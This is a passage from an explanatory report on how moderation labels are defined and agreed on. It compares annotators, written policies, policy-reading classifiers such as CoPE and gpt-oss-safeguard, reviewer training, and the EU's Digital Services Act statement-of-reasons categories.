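Even when several models assign the same label, the people who need the labels may disagree with it. If the invented platform gave three models the builders' definition, all three would label the player's joke a threat, and the reviewers would disagree with them as much as they disagree with the builders.

Something similar happened with the first version of Cisco's harassment document, which required sustained targeting of a real person and excluded political criticism of public figures. Labelling HarmBench with this version missed 26 conversations, 65 percent of those that counted as harassment, apparently by the annotators' judgement. Seventeen were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians, and six had generic targets, such as "bully a child". All four annotators had called 23 of the 26 harassment, so they mostly agreed with one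 another but not with the document.

Berlin and Swanda revised the document in small steps. By version 1.5, the miss rate was 48 percent, and F1 had risen from 0.47 to 0.65. Whether the remaining misses are errors depends on the customer. Berlin and Swanda point out that customers switch off a filter that blocks too many legitimate conversations, which is a good reason for a narrow definition. But a school using the same filter might prefer the annotators' broader definition.

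The results for non-violent crime are more encouraging. The annotators' labels and those based on the full document agreed more closely than any other pair compared, despite the dispute over piracy. The full document therefore captured more of the annotators' judgement than the short definitions did. But the annotators' job was to label data, so to find out whether a document suits frontline reviewers, a builder would have to compare labels based on it with decisions those reviewers made independently.

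### Classifiers that read the policy

To change the definition of a harm in a conventional classifier, its builders have to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. A policy-reading classifier receives the written policy with each item, so its operator can change the definition by editing the policy.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model of this type, built on Google's Gemma 2. It reads a policy and a piece of text, then answers 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if not. Its training policies contradict each other. A demeaning remark about a religious group, for example, might break a broad hate speech policy but not one that bans only calls for violence. Because the same remark appears in training with both answers, the model cannot succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

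This works only if each policy is clear. The policies define the harm, list what violates the rule and what is exempt, and give borderline examples. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. An automated system labelled the same texts under both versions, and the team examined the texts whose labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels had an F1 above 0.9. The paper also describes 0.9 as the level of agreement required among human readers, but this procedure measures how consistently one automated system applies two wordings of the same policy.

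| Test | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test set | 84% | 84% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models, but CoPE did well for its size. On harassment, 69 percent of its flags were right and it found 78 percent of the violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether harassment is harder to classify or its data is less consistent. They also trained CoPE on violent threats and drug sales, but left both out of their results tables.

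OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy as input at the time of classification, and it writes out its reasoning before answering. Berlin and Swanda included the 20-billion-parameter version in their WildChat test. When it was given the full harassment document instead of a paragraph, its disagreements with Opus fell from 15.3 to 2.8 per 1,000 on intent and from 29.3 to 1.9 on content. On most measures it was close to the largest models. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small general-purpose model, did much worse. In 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus, it flagged content that Opus had not, because it matched on keywords and did not apply the exclusions. These figures measure agreement with Opus, which may have misread the document.

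Policy-reading classifiers can work from the same page of guidance as human reviewers, rather than from a one-sentence rule. They also avoid the confusion of a training set that mixes labels made under last year's rule with labels made under this year's. If the invented platform decided to exempt jokes, its classifier could apply the exemption the same day. Small communities could enforce their own rules without collecting thousands of labels.

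But such a classifier cannot use facts it does not receive. CoPE's policies exclude, by design, anything that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which rules out the reviewers' test of whether a threat is credible. The invented platform could use CoPE to find messages that state an intention of violence and leave credibility to reviewers, but it would still need a separate label for each judgement. The classifier also would not stop reviewers from clearing a message because they think a suspension is too harsh. And because CoPE gives no reasons, a reviewer who disagreed with a flag could not tell which part of the policy had caused it. CoPE's builders tested it only in English.

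### Training, calibration and fewer categories

Companies also try to change how people label by training reviewers and holding calibration sessions, in which people label the same items and discuss their differences. They may reduce the number of categories or ask a senior colleague to settle disputes.

*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011), a meta-analysis of 96 studies, is the main evidence that these methods matter. As Berlin and Swanda summarise it, the number of categories and the intensity of training both had significant effects on agreement. But the studies also differed in many other ways. A project with the resources for intensive training may also choose clearer material or more experienced people, so the comparison does not show how much a given team would gain from more training.

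Cutting categories can also raise percentage agreement without improving anyone's understanding, because two people who are guessing agree on a tenth of the items when there are ten equally common categories and on half when there are two. Merging categories can remove real confusion too. The French doctors, for example, agreed much better about septicaemia in general than about its varieties. However, merging loses detail. If the invented platform combined threats and insults under "abuse", its reviewers would probably agree more often, but the platform could no longer use the label to send threats to an urgent queue.

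Several annotation projects report better agreement after training. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three batches of 50 documents and discussed their disagreements after each batch while the researchers revised the guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. The training took one month of a three-month project. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), agreement between pairs of annotators labelling posts from Myanmar rose from 68.75 to 93 percent by the fourth round. *Abusive Span Detection for Vietnamese Narrative Texts* (2023) reports a smaller gain after three annotators were retrained, with the F-score rising from 76.09 to 80.12 percent.

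These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of training from the effects of practice, easier batches or, in the dark web project, better guidelines. The Myanmar figure is also hard to interpret because it is a raw percentage and hate speech was rare. The rounds of training probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

Training can also widen the gap between builders and reviewers if each group trains separately. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety data set, project leads checked annotators' work two or three times a week, reviewing at least 15 of every 100 completed items and sending corrections with short explanations. Everyone also attended group training every two weeks or as needed. This routine brings annotators closer to the leads' reading of the guidelines. If a platform's builders used it with their annotators and an outsourcing firm used it with its reviewers, agreement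 could rise within each group while the two groups' definitions drifted apart.

Outsourcing makes that more likely. According to TSPA, a platform cannot directly train thousands of people at outside firms, so it usually trains a few trainers, who then teach the rest. Reviewers therefore learn the trainers' interpretation along with the guideline. A practice test of difficult cases, with answers agreed by builders and experienced reviewers, could help the platform notice a change in meaning before it affected real decisions.

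A joint calibration session would address the gap more directly. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules, used its sessions to settle when the evidence supports a rule and when a case is underdetermined, without forcing annotators to agree on ambiguous cases. In such a session, the invented platform's builders and reviewers would probably discover their disagreement about jokes within minutes. An adjudicator could then choose a definition and add the joke to the document as an example. Correcting only that one label would leave the two groups to have the same argument about the next joke.

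### Europe's shared categories

The European Union has gone further and given many companies the same list of categories. Under Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, a company that restricts a user's post or account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, whether the company used automation, the legal or contractual ground and why it applies, and how to seek redress. Platforms also submit their statements to a public database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. The rules reached smaller platforms in February 2024, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023).

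This record is much more informative than a button marked "dismiss" because it keeps the reason for a decision separate from the action. But companies write statements only when they restrict something. If a reviewer clears the player's joke, the database won't include the decision, so nobody can use it to find out which flags reviewers reject.

Platforms also have to fit their own rules into the Commission's categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to match the categories with platforms' terms and conditions. The categories and the terms seemed to cover partly different subjects, and the fit varied by type of service. The categories also overlapped, so a rule could often plausibly go in several of them. These results are tentative, since agreement with the single human annotator was only modest. However, the published list itself shows that the residual category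 overlaps with more specific ones.

This could help explain why platforms file so many decisions under a catch-all heading. They may be avoiding disclosure, but they may also have no category that clearly fits. The study covered written rules, not individual decisions, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes. *Automated Transparency* (2024) likewise found that the structure of the database gives platforms wide discretion, and *Record Sufficiency* cites several studies that found large differences in what platforms submit.

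Such differences do not prove that platforms apply the categories inconsistently, because a dating app and a marketplace have different problems to report. Similar totals would not prove consistency either, since companies can add different things to the same count, as with NCMEC's "Generative AI" box. A direct test would be to give several platforms the same posts and compare the categories they chose. Outsiders would struggle to do this from the database because platforms submit their statements without personal data, which makes it hard to trace a decision to the original post.
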